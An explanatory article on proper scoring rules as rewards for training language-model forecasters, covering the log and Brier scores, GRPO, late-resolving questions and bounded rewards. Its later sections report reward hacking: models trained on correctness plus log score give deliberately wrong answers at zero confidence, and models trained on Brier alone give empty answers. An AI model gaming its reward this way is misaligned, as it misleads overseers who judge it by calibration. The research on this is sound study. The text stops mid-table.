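# Proper scoring rules and strategic reporting when outcomes resolve late

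## Scoring rules, honest reports and how forecasts are rewarded in training

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a probability forecast and the outcome into a number. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance gets one score if it rains and another if it stays dry. The rule is proper if forecasters get their best score, on average, by reporting the probability they actually believe. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published the best-known proper rule in 1950, and the statistician I. J. Good published another in 1952. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025), researchers developed such rules into a general method for assessing forecasts in meteorology, economics and psychology during the 1970s.

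Developers now use the same formulas to reward AI models. They give a language model thousands of questions about elections, prices or court cases, score its stated probabilities once the outcomes are known, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They can do this without knowing the right probability for any question. But the proof that honest reports earn the best expected score relies on assumptions about how and when the score arrives, and many of these may not hold when outcomes take months or years to resolve. The reward may shrink with time, the question may still be open when training stops, or the official answer may be wrong.

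### Beliefs, reports and scores

For a question with a yes-or-no answer, the event is the thing that may or may not happen. The forecaster's belief, *q*, is the probability it assigns to the event, and its report, *p*, is the probability it states. The forecaster is honest if *p* equals *q*. An honest forecaster can still be poorly informed, like someone who has read nothing about the question, believes the probability is 50% and says so. Resolution is the later official settling of the question as yes (*y* = 1) or no (*y* = 0).

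The word "belief" needs some care when the forecaster is a language model. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the difficulty by using the probability of the outcome given the evidence the model has gathered. That probability is a fact about the evidence, so using it requires no view about the model's inner states or about the separate question of whether a trained model has incentives.

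*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005; journal version 2007) gives the standard definitions. A scoring rule is proper if no report has a higher expected score than the forecaster's actual belief, and strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected score. The expected score is the average of the scores for yes and no, weighted by the probabilities the forecaster assigns to them.

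Two strictly proper rules matter most. The log score is the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to what happened: ln *p* after a yes, ln(1 − *p*) after a no. The Brier score is minus the squared error, −(*p* − *y*)². Both are rewards in this form, so higher is better and a perfect forecast earns zero. (Some references, such as scoringrules' *The theory of proper scoring rules*, flip the sign and treat both as losses.)

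Why does the Brier score favour honesty? With probability *q* the event happens and the score is −(1 − *p*)². With probability 1 − *q* it doesn't, and the score is −*p*². The expected score is therefore

$$E(p) = -q(1-p)^2 - (1-q)p^2$$

and its derivative with respect to the report is

$$E'(p) = 2q(1-p) - 2(1-q)p = 2(q-p).$$

The slope is positive when the report is below the belief, negative when it is above, and zero only at *p* = *q*, so the honest report is the only maximum. Any other report lowers the expected score by *E*(*q*) − *E*(*p*) = (*q* − *p*)². A report that is 10 percentage points off lowers it by 0.01, and one that is 20 points off lowers it by 0.04.

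The log score passes the same test, since the slope of its expected value, *q*/*p* − (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*), is zero only at *p* = *q*. In the course notes *Scoring Rules*, Zhang and Ding start from the requirement that honesty be optimal and derive scores from it. If the forecaster gets *f*(*p*) after a yes and *f*(1 − *p*) after a no, honesty is optimal only if *p f*′(*p*) = (1 − *p*) *f*′(1 − *p*). Setting *f*′(*p*) = 1/*p* makes both sides equal to 1 and gives the log score. Setting *f*′(*p*) = 1 − *p* makes both sides *p*(1 − *p*) and gives the Brier score, up to scale.

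The table shows the expected scores of four possible reports for a forecaster who thinks a yes is 70% likely. The last column uses a third rule, the linear score, which gives *p* after a yes and 1 − *p* after a no.

| Report | Brier if yes | Brier if no | Brier, expected | Log, expected | Linear, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.693 | 0.50 |
| 70% | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 | −0.611 | 0.58 |
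| 90% | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 | −0.765 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0 | −1 | −0.30 | −∞ | 0.70 |

Under the Brier and log scores, 70% is the best of the four. (Other scales are in use. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, give a 70% report 0.82 after a yes and 0.02 after a no, which is the Brier score doubled and raised by one. Multiplying a rule by a positive constant, or adding a constant, leaves the best report where it was.)

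The linear score looks just as reasonable but rewards exaggeration. If a forecaster believes an event has probability *q* and reports *p*, the expected score is *qp* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *p*), a straight line in *p* with slope 2*q* − 1. The best report is therefore 100% for any belief above 50% and 0% for any belief below it. In Zhang and Ding's example, someone who thinks snow has a 60% chance does best by claiming certainty. Reports made to maximize this score reveal only which side of 50% the forecaster's belief is on.

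A scoring rule that is proper but not strictly proper is not much better than an improper one. Suppose a forecaster scores 1 if the outcome it called more likely happens, and 0 otherwise. If it believes that outcome has a 70% chance, reporting 70% earns an expected score of 0.70, but so does reporting 51% or 99%. The rule gives the forecaster no reason to report its actual belief rather than exaggerate.

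### The general form

There are infinitely many proper scoring rules, and all of them come from convex functions, meaning curves that bend upward. McCarthy stated this for a finite number of outcomes in 1956, Leonard Savage developed it in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery proved a rigorous version that also covers forecasts of continuous quantities. For a yes-or-no question, take any convex function *G* on the interval from 0 to 1, with slope *G*′. The rule is

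$$S(p,1) = G(p) + (1-p)\,G'(p), \qquad S(p,0) = G(p) - p\,G'(p).$$

The formulas can be read from a graph of the convex curve *G*. The score for a report *p* is the height of the tangent to *G* at *p*, measured at 1 if the answer is yes and at 0 if it is no. For a forecaster with belief *q*, the expected score is the height of that tangent at *q*. A convex curve never dips below its tangents, so no report has an expected score above *G*(*q*), and reporting *q* gives exactly that score. *G* is therefore the expected score of an honest forecaster. For the Brier score it is −*q*(1 − *q*), which gives the −0.21 in the table, and for the log score it is *q* ln *q* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*). If the curve has no straight stretches, the rule is strictly proper. All such rules have the same best report, but *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) reports that five of them, used as rewards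 for the same model, were associated with noticeably different forecasters.

### One step of training

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained Qwen3-32B, an open language model, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions drawn from news. For each question, the model receives only information published up to a certain date and makes four separate reasoning attempts, each ending in a probability. A second model, which stays fixed during training and never sees the forecasts, uses later news to determine whether the event happened. The training program then computes a log score for each probability and subtracts the average of the four scores from each. It adjusts the forecasting model to make above-average attempts more likely and below-average attempts less likely, processing 32 events at a time.

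This way of comparing several sampled answers to the same question is called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). A policy is the model at a given stage of training, seen as a rule for producing outputs. An episode is the span over which a policy's reward is added up, which here is a single forecast.

Suppose that the four reports are 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%. If the answer is yes, their log scores minus the group average are −0.25, −0.06, +0.09 and +0.22, so the update favours 80%. If the answer is no, they are +0.41, +0.19, −0.10 and −0.50, so the update favours 50%. The 70% report doesn't score highest in either case. But if the model is trained on many such questions, of which 70% resolve yes, the average relative scores are −0.049, +0.011, +0.033 and +0.005, and 70% scores highest. The training signal for an honest probability therefore exists only across many questions. Calibration,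 the agreement between stated probabilities and the frequencies with which events happen, also exists only across many questions. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) describes a forecast of 0.7 as calibrated "only in aggregate".

The procedure seems to work on questions that resolve quickly. The mean Brier score of the model in *Future-as-Label* rose from −0.247 to −0.179 on 293 questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting platform. Answering 50% every time earns −0.25, so the untrained model did only slightly better than that. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, fell from 0.22 to 0.10 with training.

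GRPO as originally designed also divides the group's scores by their standard deviation. Ye and colleagues show that subtracting the average doesn't change the direction of the expected update, but the division can scale the scores for different outcomes by different amounts and so pull the best report away from the belief. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) found that a model trained with the division put 39.3% of its forecasts below 10% or above 90%, many of them at exactly 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% for a model trained without it. Several later projects have left the division out.

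*AlphaBet* uses a more elaborate version of the same approach. The model runs its own searches and forecasts each event on several dates, seeing only what had been published by each date, and each forecast is scored against the eventual outcome. This produced 3,965 forecasting tasks from 1,028 events. Ye and colleagues also compare the model with an ideal forecaster that reports the correct probability given everything published by each date. Even that forecaster scores below zero on average when the outcome is still uncertain. The paper proves that the model's expected shortfall from this ideal has two parts, one from evidence it failed to find and one from misreporting the evidence it found, and a strictly proper score penalizes both.

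All the training runs described so far used events that were already over. *OpenForecaster*, a post about a forecasting model of that name, explains that developers would have to wait at least weeks for a useful signal from future events. A language model has no knowledge of events after the date of its last training data, so developers can use replay, which means asking the current model a question that has already resolved while showing it only information from before the resolution.

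*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on live forecasts. Every evening at 20:00 the models forecast events due to resolve the next day. At 20:30 the next evening a program looked up the answers, calculated the Brier scores and updated the models. Accuracy and calibration generally improved over eight days of training. But over five days of observation, the program could not retrieve answers on schedule for an average of 35.65% of the questions, because a source had not yet published the answer or the event had been postponed or cancelled. The program discarded those questions.

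### A ten-year question

Training questions often ask whether something will happen by a deadline. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026) describes how Mantic, a forecasting company, trained OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will [event] occur before [date]?" Those questions dated from August 2024 to December 2025, so none involved a long wait.

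Suppose an event has a 30% chance of happening within ten years, spread evenly at 3% each year. A question about whether it will happen resolves yes as soon as it does, but can't resolve no until the end of year ten. This is an open-date question, which can close as soon as the event happens or becomes impossible. A fixed-date question, such as who wins an election on a scheduled day, closes on that day whatever the answer.

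The honest report at the outset is 30%. Under the Brier score it earns −0.49 after a yes and −0.09 after a no, for an expected −0.21. The yes scores can arrive much earlier, though. By the end of year five, 15% of such questions will have resolved, all of them yes, and the other 85% will still be open. A developer who collected only resolved questions then would see only cases in which the event happened. This problem matters enough even over short horizons that Turtel and colleagues (2025) restricted their test set to questions originally scheduled to close before they assembled it. The honest forecast also changes while a question is open. If the event hasn't happened after five years, the remaining chance is 15 out of 85, or about 17.6%, even without other news.

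### What honesty needs

A reward is incentive-compatible if honest reporting is the forecaster's best strategy under it. A strictly proper scoring rule secures this, for the ten-year question or any other, under five conditions:

- The forecaster, or the training procedure that shapes it, maximizes the expected score, and not something else such as the chance of finishing first in a contest.
- All outcomes carry equal weight, so that a score earned on a yes counts for exactly as much as the same score earned on a no.
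- Resolution is correct, in that the official answer matches what happened.
- Rewards add up across questions, because sums of proper scores stay proper, as Gneiting and Raftery note, while ratios such as the "skill scores" that meteorologists use to compare a forecaster with a reference forecast generally do not.
- The report changes neither the outcome of the event nor any reward that the forecaster collects later.

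## Log, Brier and other proper scores compared as training rewards

Every strictly proper rule gives the honest report the highest expected score, but the rules differ in how much lower they score other reports. This difference wouldn't matter to a forecaster that could always find the best report, but a model in training approaches that report only through many small updates. How quickly it improves, and on which questions, may depend on how much lower the rule scores worse reports.

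### The price of an error

Take an event with a true chance of 0.1% and a model that reports 1%. The error lowers the expected Brier score by (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. The expected log score falls by

$$q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p},$$

which comes to 0.0067 with *q* = 0.001 and *p* = 0.01.

The ratio of those two numbers means little by itself, because either rule stays proper when multiplied by a positive constant. A fairer comparison sets each penalty against the penalty for another error under the same rule. Reporting 60% when the truth is 50% adds an expected penalty of 0.01 under the Brier score and 0.0204 under the log score. Reporting 1% when the truth is 0.1% is about a third as bad as that under the log score, but less than a hundredth as bad under the Brier score. A model trained with the Brier score on a mixture of questions therefore gains almost no reward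 from correcting the smaller error.

The log score's heavier penalty also brings more noise. If an event's true probability is 0.1%, a report of 0.1% beats a report of 1% by 0.009 under the log score when the event doesn't happen, and loses by 2.3 when it does. The standard deviation of that difference is about 11 times its average, compared with 7 times under the Brier score. The log score gives errors about rare events more weight in the total, but a single outcome is no better evidence of them.

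The direction of an error can matter too. The Brier score penalizes overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. Under the log score, reporting 0.1% when the true probability is 1% adds 0.014 to the expected loss, twice as much as reporting 1% when the truth is 0.1%. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, tested whether such asymmetries affect trained models. Their models answered reading and mathematics questions and stated how confident they were. Some reward schemes penalized slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence, and others did the opposite. Compared with models trained under the other schemes, the models tended to lean toward the error that their own scheme penalized less. This is indirect evidence about forecasting, since a model that chooses its own answer can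 also influence whether it is right, but it suggests that how a rule penalizes reports away from the optimum affects what a model learns.

### Where each rule puts its weight

A weight function, *w*(*c*), describes that shape. If the belief is *q* and the report is *p*, the expected loss from misreporting is

$$\int_q^p (c-q)\,w(c)\,dc.$$

The formula can describe people who use the forecast to make a decision, each with a threshold *c* for acting. Someone who carries an umbrella whenever the chance of rain exceeds 30% will carry it whether the forecast is 40% or 60%. An error harms only people whose threshold lies between the belief and the report, and *w*(*c*) is the weight the rule gives to people with threshold *c*. This weight is also the second derivative of the convex curve *G* from the previous section. It is 2 everywhere for the Brier score, while for the log score it is 1/(*c*(1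 − *c*)), which grows without limit as *c* approaches 0 or 1.

The spherical score takes the probability that the report gave to the actual outcome and divides it by √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). Its weight is 1/(*c*² + (1 − *c*)²)^{3/2}, so it leans gently towards the middle. The beta scores are a family that starts from the weight and works back to the score:

$$S(p,1) = -\int_p^1 (1-c)\,w(c)\,dc, \qquad S(p,0) = -\int_0^p c\,w(c)\,dc,$$

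with *w*(*c*) proportional to *c*^{α−1}(1 − *c*)^{β−1}. The designer chooses α and β to move the weight around. Beta(1,1) has constant weight and is the Brier score on another scale. Beta(8,8) concentrates its weight around 50%, and Beta(2,8) around 12.5%. The table gives each rule's weight at four probabilities, relative to its own weight at 50%.

| Rule | At 1% | At 10% | At 50% | At 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
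| Log | 25 | 2.8 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Brier | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spherical | 0.36 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.48 |
| Beta(2,8) | 2.4 | 12 | 1 | 0.00002 |
| Beta(8,8) | below 0.000001 | 0.0008 | 1 | 0.0008 |

Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low probabilities, but little on extremely low ones. Its weight at 0.1% is only about 2% of its peak. It also hardly distinguishes 85% from 95%.

### Studies with one rule each

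Two studies from Lightning Rod Labs, a company that trains forecasting models, showed that both the Brier and log scores can work as rewards. In 2025, Turtel and colleagues used the Brier score to train a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. They picked a random date before each question's scheduled close and gave the model news headlines from before that date. They trained the model on 10,000 questions in a single chronological pass. In later runs, they added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from news and other data.

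The best trained version combined seven forecasts per question and had a mean Brier score of −0.190 on 1,265 later questions, compared with −0.215 for the same model before training and −0.202 for o1, then a leading OpenAI reasoning model. Its calibration error was 0.062, compared with 0.093 for o1. Its advantage over o1 in Brier score was statistically significant only at the 5% level, and the advantage of a second trained version, which scored −0.192, was not significant at that level. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* treats the result as suggestive but not conclusive evidence that a good reward can partly make up for a smaller model.

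*Future-as-Label* switched to the log score. Besides the Metaculus gains described earlier, Turtel and colleagues tested their model on 500 questions generated from news. Training improved its Brier score from −0.243 to −0.198 and cut its calibration error from 0.17 to 0.06. Qwen3-235B, an untrained model from the same family with seven times as many parameters, scored only −0.226. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained smaller model didn't help, scoring −0.248. The training forecasts dated from July 2024 to January 2025 and the test forecasts from February 2025 or later, so the model couldn't have learned the test outcomes during training.

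The larger model's results also show that two proper rules can rank the same forecasts differently against a baseline. Its Brier score of −0.226 is better than the −0.25 from always forecasting 50%, but its log score of −0.714 is worse than the baseline's −0.693. Confident misses can produce this pattern because the log score penalizes them much more heavily than the Brier score does.

The two studies can't show which rule works better as a training reward, because they also used different models, questions and training algorithms.

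### Five rules, one model

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, researchers from Lightning Rod Labs, INSEAD and the University of Pennsylvania trained GPT-OSS-120B in five separate runs, using the log, Brier, spherical, Beta(2,8) and Beta(8,8) scores as rewards and keeping everything else the same. Each run lasted 200 steps, with eight sampled forecasts per question. The researchers limited every probability to between 0.1% and 99.9%, which weakens the log score's extreme penalties.

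The questions came from news between July 2024 and January 2026 and were about events 7 to 90 days ahead. One was whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or end of its 50% tariffs on Indian imports before March 1, given information up to January 15, 2026. Of the 7,076 training questions, 27.0% resolved yes, as did 28.5% of the 965 test questions. Each model answered every test question five times, and the main results pool all five answers.

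In the table below, AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen event that happened than to a randomly chosen one that didn't. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Tokens are the word fragments a language model produces.

| Training reward | Log score | Brier score | Calibration error | AUC | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | −0.5132 | −0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 | 454 |
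| Brier | −0.5185 | −0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | −0.5273 | −0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 | 363 |
| Beta(2,8) | −0.5223 | −0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 | 790 |
| Beta(8,8) | −0.5536 | −0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 | 2,692 |
| None (untrained) | −0.5585 | −0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 | 663 |

Training improved on the untrained model under every rule, and the improvement was significant at the 1% level for four of the rules and at the 5% level for Beta(8,8). Under the Brier score, always forecasting 28.5% would have earned about −0.204 on these questions. The untrained model beat that by 0.018 and the Brier-trained model by 0.039.

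The Beta(8,8) model was the outlier among the five trained models, and it came last even when the researchers scored them all with Beta(8,8), the rule it was trained on. The rule's weights may explain this. When fewer than three in ten events happen, many honest forecasts lie far below 50%, where the rule penalizes mistakes very little. A model that says 20% when it should say 5% gets hardly any correction. But there was only one Beta(8,8) run, and its answers were about seven times as long as the spherical model's, so something else may have gone wrong.

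The unequal lengths are a problem for the whole comparison because the models had the same number of training steps and sampled answers but not the same amount of computation. The researchers also used only one learning rate, so a rule that did badly might do better at another.

### Which differences hold up

In the main comparison, the log-trained model had the best log score and the Brier-trained model had the best Brier score, but this ranking changed with the way answers were scored. When the researchers scored only one answer per question, the Beta(2,8) model came first on both measures and had the lowest calibration error. When they scored the median of five answers, the Brier-trained model came first on both.

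They also repeated the log and Brier training three times each, with different random seeds. Under the Brier reward, the three Brier scores ranged from −0.168 to −0.164, a wider spread than the gap between the best and fourth-best rules in the table. Averaged over the seeds, the log-trained models scored −0.1651 and the Brier-trained models −0.1662, reversing the order. Both had an average AUC of 0.7395. The log-trained models were better calibrated on average, with an error of 0.043 against 0.066, but the worst log-trained model was less well calibrated than the best Brier-trained one.

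One difference that did hold up was in how the log-trained and Brier-trained models improved. The researchers used a statistical model to divide each improvement over the untrained model into reduced bias, reduced noise and added information. Bias is a tendency to forecast too high or too low across the board, noise is variation in the forecasts unrelated to the outcome, and information is how closely the forecasts follow what actually happens. In the main comparison, training on the log score cut the untrained model's Brier loss by 6.1% through reduced bias, 2.6% through reduced noise and 1.3% through added information. Training on the Brier score cut it by 5.8%, 0.4% and 3.7% respectively. The contrast in information and noise held under all three ways of counting answers and across the three seeds, where the log-trained models also had less bias.

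Someone who can average many forecasts might therefore prefer the Brier-trained model, since averaging removes noise but can't add information, while someone who has to act on a single forecast might prefer the log-trained one. But most of the gain for both models came from correcting bias, and both gave far more low probabilities than the untrained model. Much of what they learned may simply be that most things people write forecasting questions about don't happen, which any of these rules can teach.

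### Learning from a single outcome

All five runs scored each forecast against one realized outcome, and some researchers think this is a bigger obstacle than the choice of rule. If the true chance is 50% and the report is 60%, the slope of the Brier score should average −0.2, which pushes the report down. On any one question, though, the slope is either +0.8 or −1.2, so the noise is five times as large as the signal.

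Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, studied this in American football. At each play, a model states the probability that the team with the ball will win the game. Rewarding it with the Brier score against the actual result made its calibration worse. Singh and colleagues blame both the noise and updates that were meant to improve the final probability but made the model's written reasoning incoherent. The survey mentioned above similarly warns that training on a known outcome may encourage a model to explain that outcome instead of weighing the evidence available beforehand.

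Singh and colleagues replaced the result of the game with a win rate, estimated from how often teams in similar situations had won past games. If the estimate is right, this removes the noise of individual results without changing the best report, and misreporting still reduces the expected reward by (*p* − *q*)². If the estimate is wrong, the model learns the wrong rate. They also avoided updating the model on its reasoning, either by having it answer directly or by applying updates only to the final answer.

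With this reward, a 7-billion-parameter model that answered directly became as well calibrated as the betting market. But its Brier score was no better than that of a simple table-based estimator, so the training seems to have taught it roughly what a table could provide. The method also needs a long record of similar situations. A football season supplies thousands, but no comparable record exists for predicting whether a particular ceasefire will hold.

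Single outcomes worked for news questions but failed here, possibly because all the plays in a football game share one result. A thousand plays may contain only a handful of independent outcomes, while a thousand news questions usually contain many more.

Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tried to isolate the effect of noise using arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75, each treated as a percentage chance. One version of a small model was rewarded for getting close to the answer, a second was rewarded based only on a yes or no drawn with that chance, and a third was rewarded only for formatting its answer correctly. After 512 examples, they gave the right number about 75%, 65% and 67.5% of the time, respectively, so the version trained on random outcomes did slightly worse on average than the one rewarded only for formatting.

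On real events, Levy's models settled on 50% for every question when he trained them on outcomes. They improved when he scored them against current Polymarket prices instead. But he used the standard form of GRPO, which divides by the standard deviation, and in a note added in October 2026 he says this weakens his outcome-based results. The failure may have come as much from that division as from the noise. The Lightning Rod studies left out the division, and their models did learn from outcomes.

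### Human forecasters and longer waits

On the 2025 test set, the trained model earned a Brier score of −0.190, worse than the −0.151 earned by Polymarket's prices. That gap of 0.039 was larger than the 0.025 that training had gained. The model's forecasts still contained some information that the prices lacked. In a simulation, Turtel and colleagues had the model bet one share on every question, and it made $52 on stakes of $433, almost entirely on questions that the market priced between 40% and 60%. Where the market was confident, the model did no better than chance against it. This was a small model from early 2025, and stronger ones have appeared since. In the football study, the market had a slightly better Brier score than both the trained model and a leading general-purpose model, which Singh and colleagues attribute to live information from the game that neither model had.

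None of these studies involved a long wait. The news questions resolved within three months, and the football games within an afternoon. A developer who wants good ten-year forecasts might train on one-year questions instead, and then the choice of rule could matter more than it did in the five-rule experiment. In the ten-year example, the honest report is 30% for the whole decade and 3% for the first year. Suppose a model reports a third of each probability, 10% and 1%. Under the Brier score, the ten-year error adds 0.04 to the expected penalty and the one-year error adds 0.0004, which is 100 times smaller. Under the log score, they add 0.154 and 0.013, so the one-year figure is only about 12 times smaller. Shortening the question therefore weakens the incentive to correct the error under both rules, but far more under the Brier score.

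## Bounded, clipped and capped rewards

The log score has no lower limit. If a model gives 0% to an event and the event happens, its score is minus infinity. The average for its group of sampled answers is then minus infinity too, so the training program can't compute an update. Developers therefore limit the penalty. Two ways of doing this look almost identical in code but reward different reports.

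### Clipping the report or flooring the logarithm

One way to bound the log score is to clip the report. Before scoring, the program replaces any probability below 0.1% with 0.1%, and any above 99.9% with 99.9%. The five-rule experiment in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* used these limits, which keep the log score from falling below about −6.9. A forecaster whose belief lies between the limits still does best to report it. One whose belief is 0.02% gets the same score whether it reports 0%, 0.02% or 0.1%. Honesty is still optimal, but other reports are equally good, so the clipped rule is proper but not strictly proper.

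The other way is to leave the report unchanged and put a floor, ε, under the probability inside the logarithm. The score is then ln max(*p*, ε) after a yes and ln max(1 − *p*, ε) after a no. With ε at 0.1%, the worst score is again −6.9. But lowering the report from 0.1% to zero doesn't change the score if the event happens, and raises it slightly if the event doesn't. Zero therefore beats every other report below the floor and, in expectation, some honest reports above the floor.

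To see which ones, compare the expected scores. An honest report above the floor earns *q* ln *q* + (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *q*), and a report of zero earns *q* ln ε. Zero is better when

$$\ln\frac{q}{\varepsilon} < -\frac{1-q}{q}\ln(1-q).$$

For small *q* the right-hand side is very close to 1, so the best report is zero whenever *q* is below about *e*ε, or 2.7 times the floor. With a floor of 0.1%, this applies to any belief under about 0.27%. Likewise, the best report for any belief above about 99.73% is 100%.

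The table checks this for a belief of 0.2%.

| Report | Score if yes | Score if no | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2%, under either method | −6.215 | −0.0020 | −0.01443 |
| 0%, report clipped | −6.908 | −0.0010 | −0.01481 |
| 0%, logarithm floored | −6.908 | 0 | −0.01382 |

Reporting zero scores worse than the honest report under clipping and better under flooring. The difference is tiny, but reporting zero is rewarded on 998 questions out of 1,000, so training would push a model slightly but steadily towards it.

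Ye and colleagues trained their main models on the Brier score, but in a side experiment they used a floored log score, which treats any probability below 0.001 for the actual outcome as 0.001. They acknowledge that this score doesn't strictly guarantee honesty. Their training questions had between five and six possible answers on average, and roughly the same threshold applies to each unlikely answer.

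Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (*Rewarding Doubt*, 2025) trained language models to state their confidence in answers to trivia questions, using a log score clipped at 0.1%. They acknowledge that clipping removes the incentive to distinguish between confidence levels beyond the limits, but call the effect minor. They are probably right for trivia. The models could only report whole numbers from 0 to 10, and that scale loses more information about confidence than the clipping does. If 0 counts as 0.1% and 1 as 10%, reporting 0 maximizes the expected score for any belief below about 2.2%.

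Clipping can still distort forecasts of distant, unlikely events. In the ten-year example, the event has a 3% chance of happening in each year, or 0.25% in each month. Suppose a developer asks at the outset about each of the 120 months separately and floors the logarithm at 0.1%. The best report is then zero for every month, even though there is a 30% chance that the event will happen in one of them. Anyone who adds up the reports would conclude that the event can't happen.

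Clipping does less harm here because it never makes an honest report worse than a dishonest one. It does remove any reason to distinguish a yearly risk of 1 in 2,000 from one of 1 in 200,000, which over a century come to about 5% and 0.05%. But a model could hardly learn that distinction from outcomes. If all 7,076 training questions in the five-rule experiment had concerned events with a 0.1% chance, only about seven would have resolved yes. A developer who needs bounded rewards should clip the report before scoring either outcome, or use a rule that is already bounded, such as the Brier score.

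### When the model also chooses the answer

In many training tasks, the model writes its own answer to a question as well as stating the probability that the answer is right. The developer wants both good answers and honest confidence. The obvious reward is one point for a correct answer plus a proper score for the stated probability, but with the log score this can reward wrong answers.

Suppose the model's best answer has a probability *p* of being right and it says so honestly. Its expected reward is *p* minus the entropy of *p*, a measure of uncertainty:

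$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p).$$

At 50% this comes to 0.5 − 0.693, or −0.19. The model could instead get a higher total of 0 by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. It would earn no point for correctness but lose nothing for its confidence. With the Brier score, the expected reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*), or *p*², which is never negative and rises as the answer becomes more likely to be correct.

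| Chance that the best answer is right | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 65% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness plus log score | 0 | −0.23 | −0.31 | −0.19 | 0.003 | 0.57 |
| Correctness plus Brier score | 0 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.81 |

Damani, Puri and colleagues proved a general version of this result in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025). Suppose a correct answer earns a bonus of λ points. An honest model's expected score is then λ*p* + *G*(*p*), where *G* is the convex function behind the scoring rule. Choosing an answer with a higher *p* never lowers this score if the slope, λ + *G*′(*p*), is never negative. For the Brier score, *G*′(*p*) is 2*p* − 1, which is at least −1, so a bonus of one point is just enough. For the log score, *G*′(*p*) is ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which falls without limit as *p* approaches zero, so no finite bonus is enough. Any bounded proper score meets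 the condition if the bonus is large enough.

The slope is the reward for being right with a stated confidence of *p*, minus the reward for being wrong with that same confidence. At 10% confidence, correctness plus the log score gives −1.30 for a right answer and −0.11 for a wrong one, so the model gets a higher reward if its answer is wrong.

Damani and colleagues used reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR) to train a 7-billion-parameter model, rewarding it for correctness plus the Brier score. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of them so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. On test questions, the RLCR model was right 62.1% of the time, against 63.0% for the same model trained on correctness alone, and its calibration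 error was 0.03 instead of 0.37. Asking the correctness-only model to analyse its own uncertainty before stating a confidence reduced its error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

The improvement carried over only partly to six unfamiliar question sets, where the calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after correctness-only training and 0.40 before any training.

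To test the exploit, they built a small guessing game. The model saw up to five draws from a distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong, and report a confidence of 0. The Brier-trained model predicted correctly 34.4% of the time. The log-trained model answered −1 almost every time and had zero accuracy. Its calibration was perfect, so a developer who looked only at calibration would have preferred it.

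The exploit was easy to find in this game because the instructions mentioned the −1 option. On HotpotQA, with no such hint, the log-trained model reached 59.5% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.07, both slightly worse than the Brier-trained model's results, but the researchers saw no sign of deliberate wrong answers. They suspect that whether the exploit appears depends on the data and the size of the model.

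Another solution is to train the confidence separately from the answer. Bani-Harouni and colleagues had the model answer first, then treated the answer as fixed and trained only the confidence. Accuracy on their main trivia set stayed at 63.1%, while the calibration error fell from 0.35 to 0.02. Without that separation, even the Brier score fails if there is no separate reward for correctness. When Damani and colleagues rewarded whole responses with the Brier score alone, the model learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence.

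### Which confidence rewards can be gamed

Tan and colleagues found the exploit on ordinary question sets. They also worked out a more general condition for schemes in which the bonus for a correct answer can vary with the stated confidence. Under a proper score, the reward for a right answer rises with confidence and the reward for a wrong answer falls, so the gap between them is smallest at the lowest confidence the model can state. If a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at that confidence, the model never gains by giving a worse answer.

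Boundedness is therefore sufficient if the bonus is large enough, but it isn't necessary. One of their schemes gives *c* for a right answer with confidence *c*, and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. Its penalty for confident mistakes is unlimited, yet nobody can gain by deliberately answering wrongly. Only the penalty for being right with low confidence has to be limited. A bounded rule can also fail if the bonus is too small. For example, doubling the weight of the Brier score without raising the bonus makes giving up worthwhile when the chance of being right is below 50%.

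The table gives the accuracy of a 3-billion-parameter model after training under each of five schemes on a version of HotpotQA with two randomly chosen paragraphs removed from each question. In theory, when the model's chance of being right is below the value in the second column, a deliberately wrong answer has a higher expected reward.

| Reward | Giving up pays below | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
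| Correctness only | never | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Plus Brier | never | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
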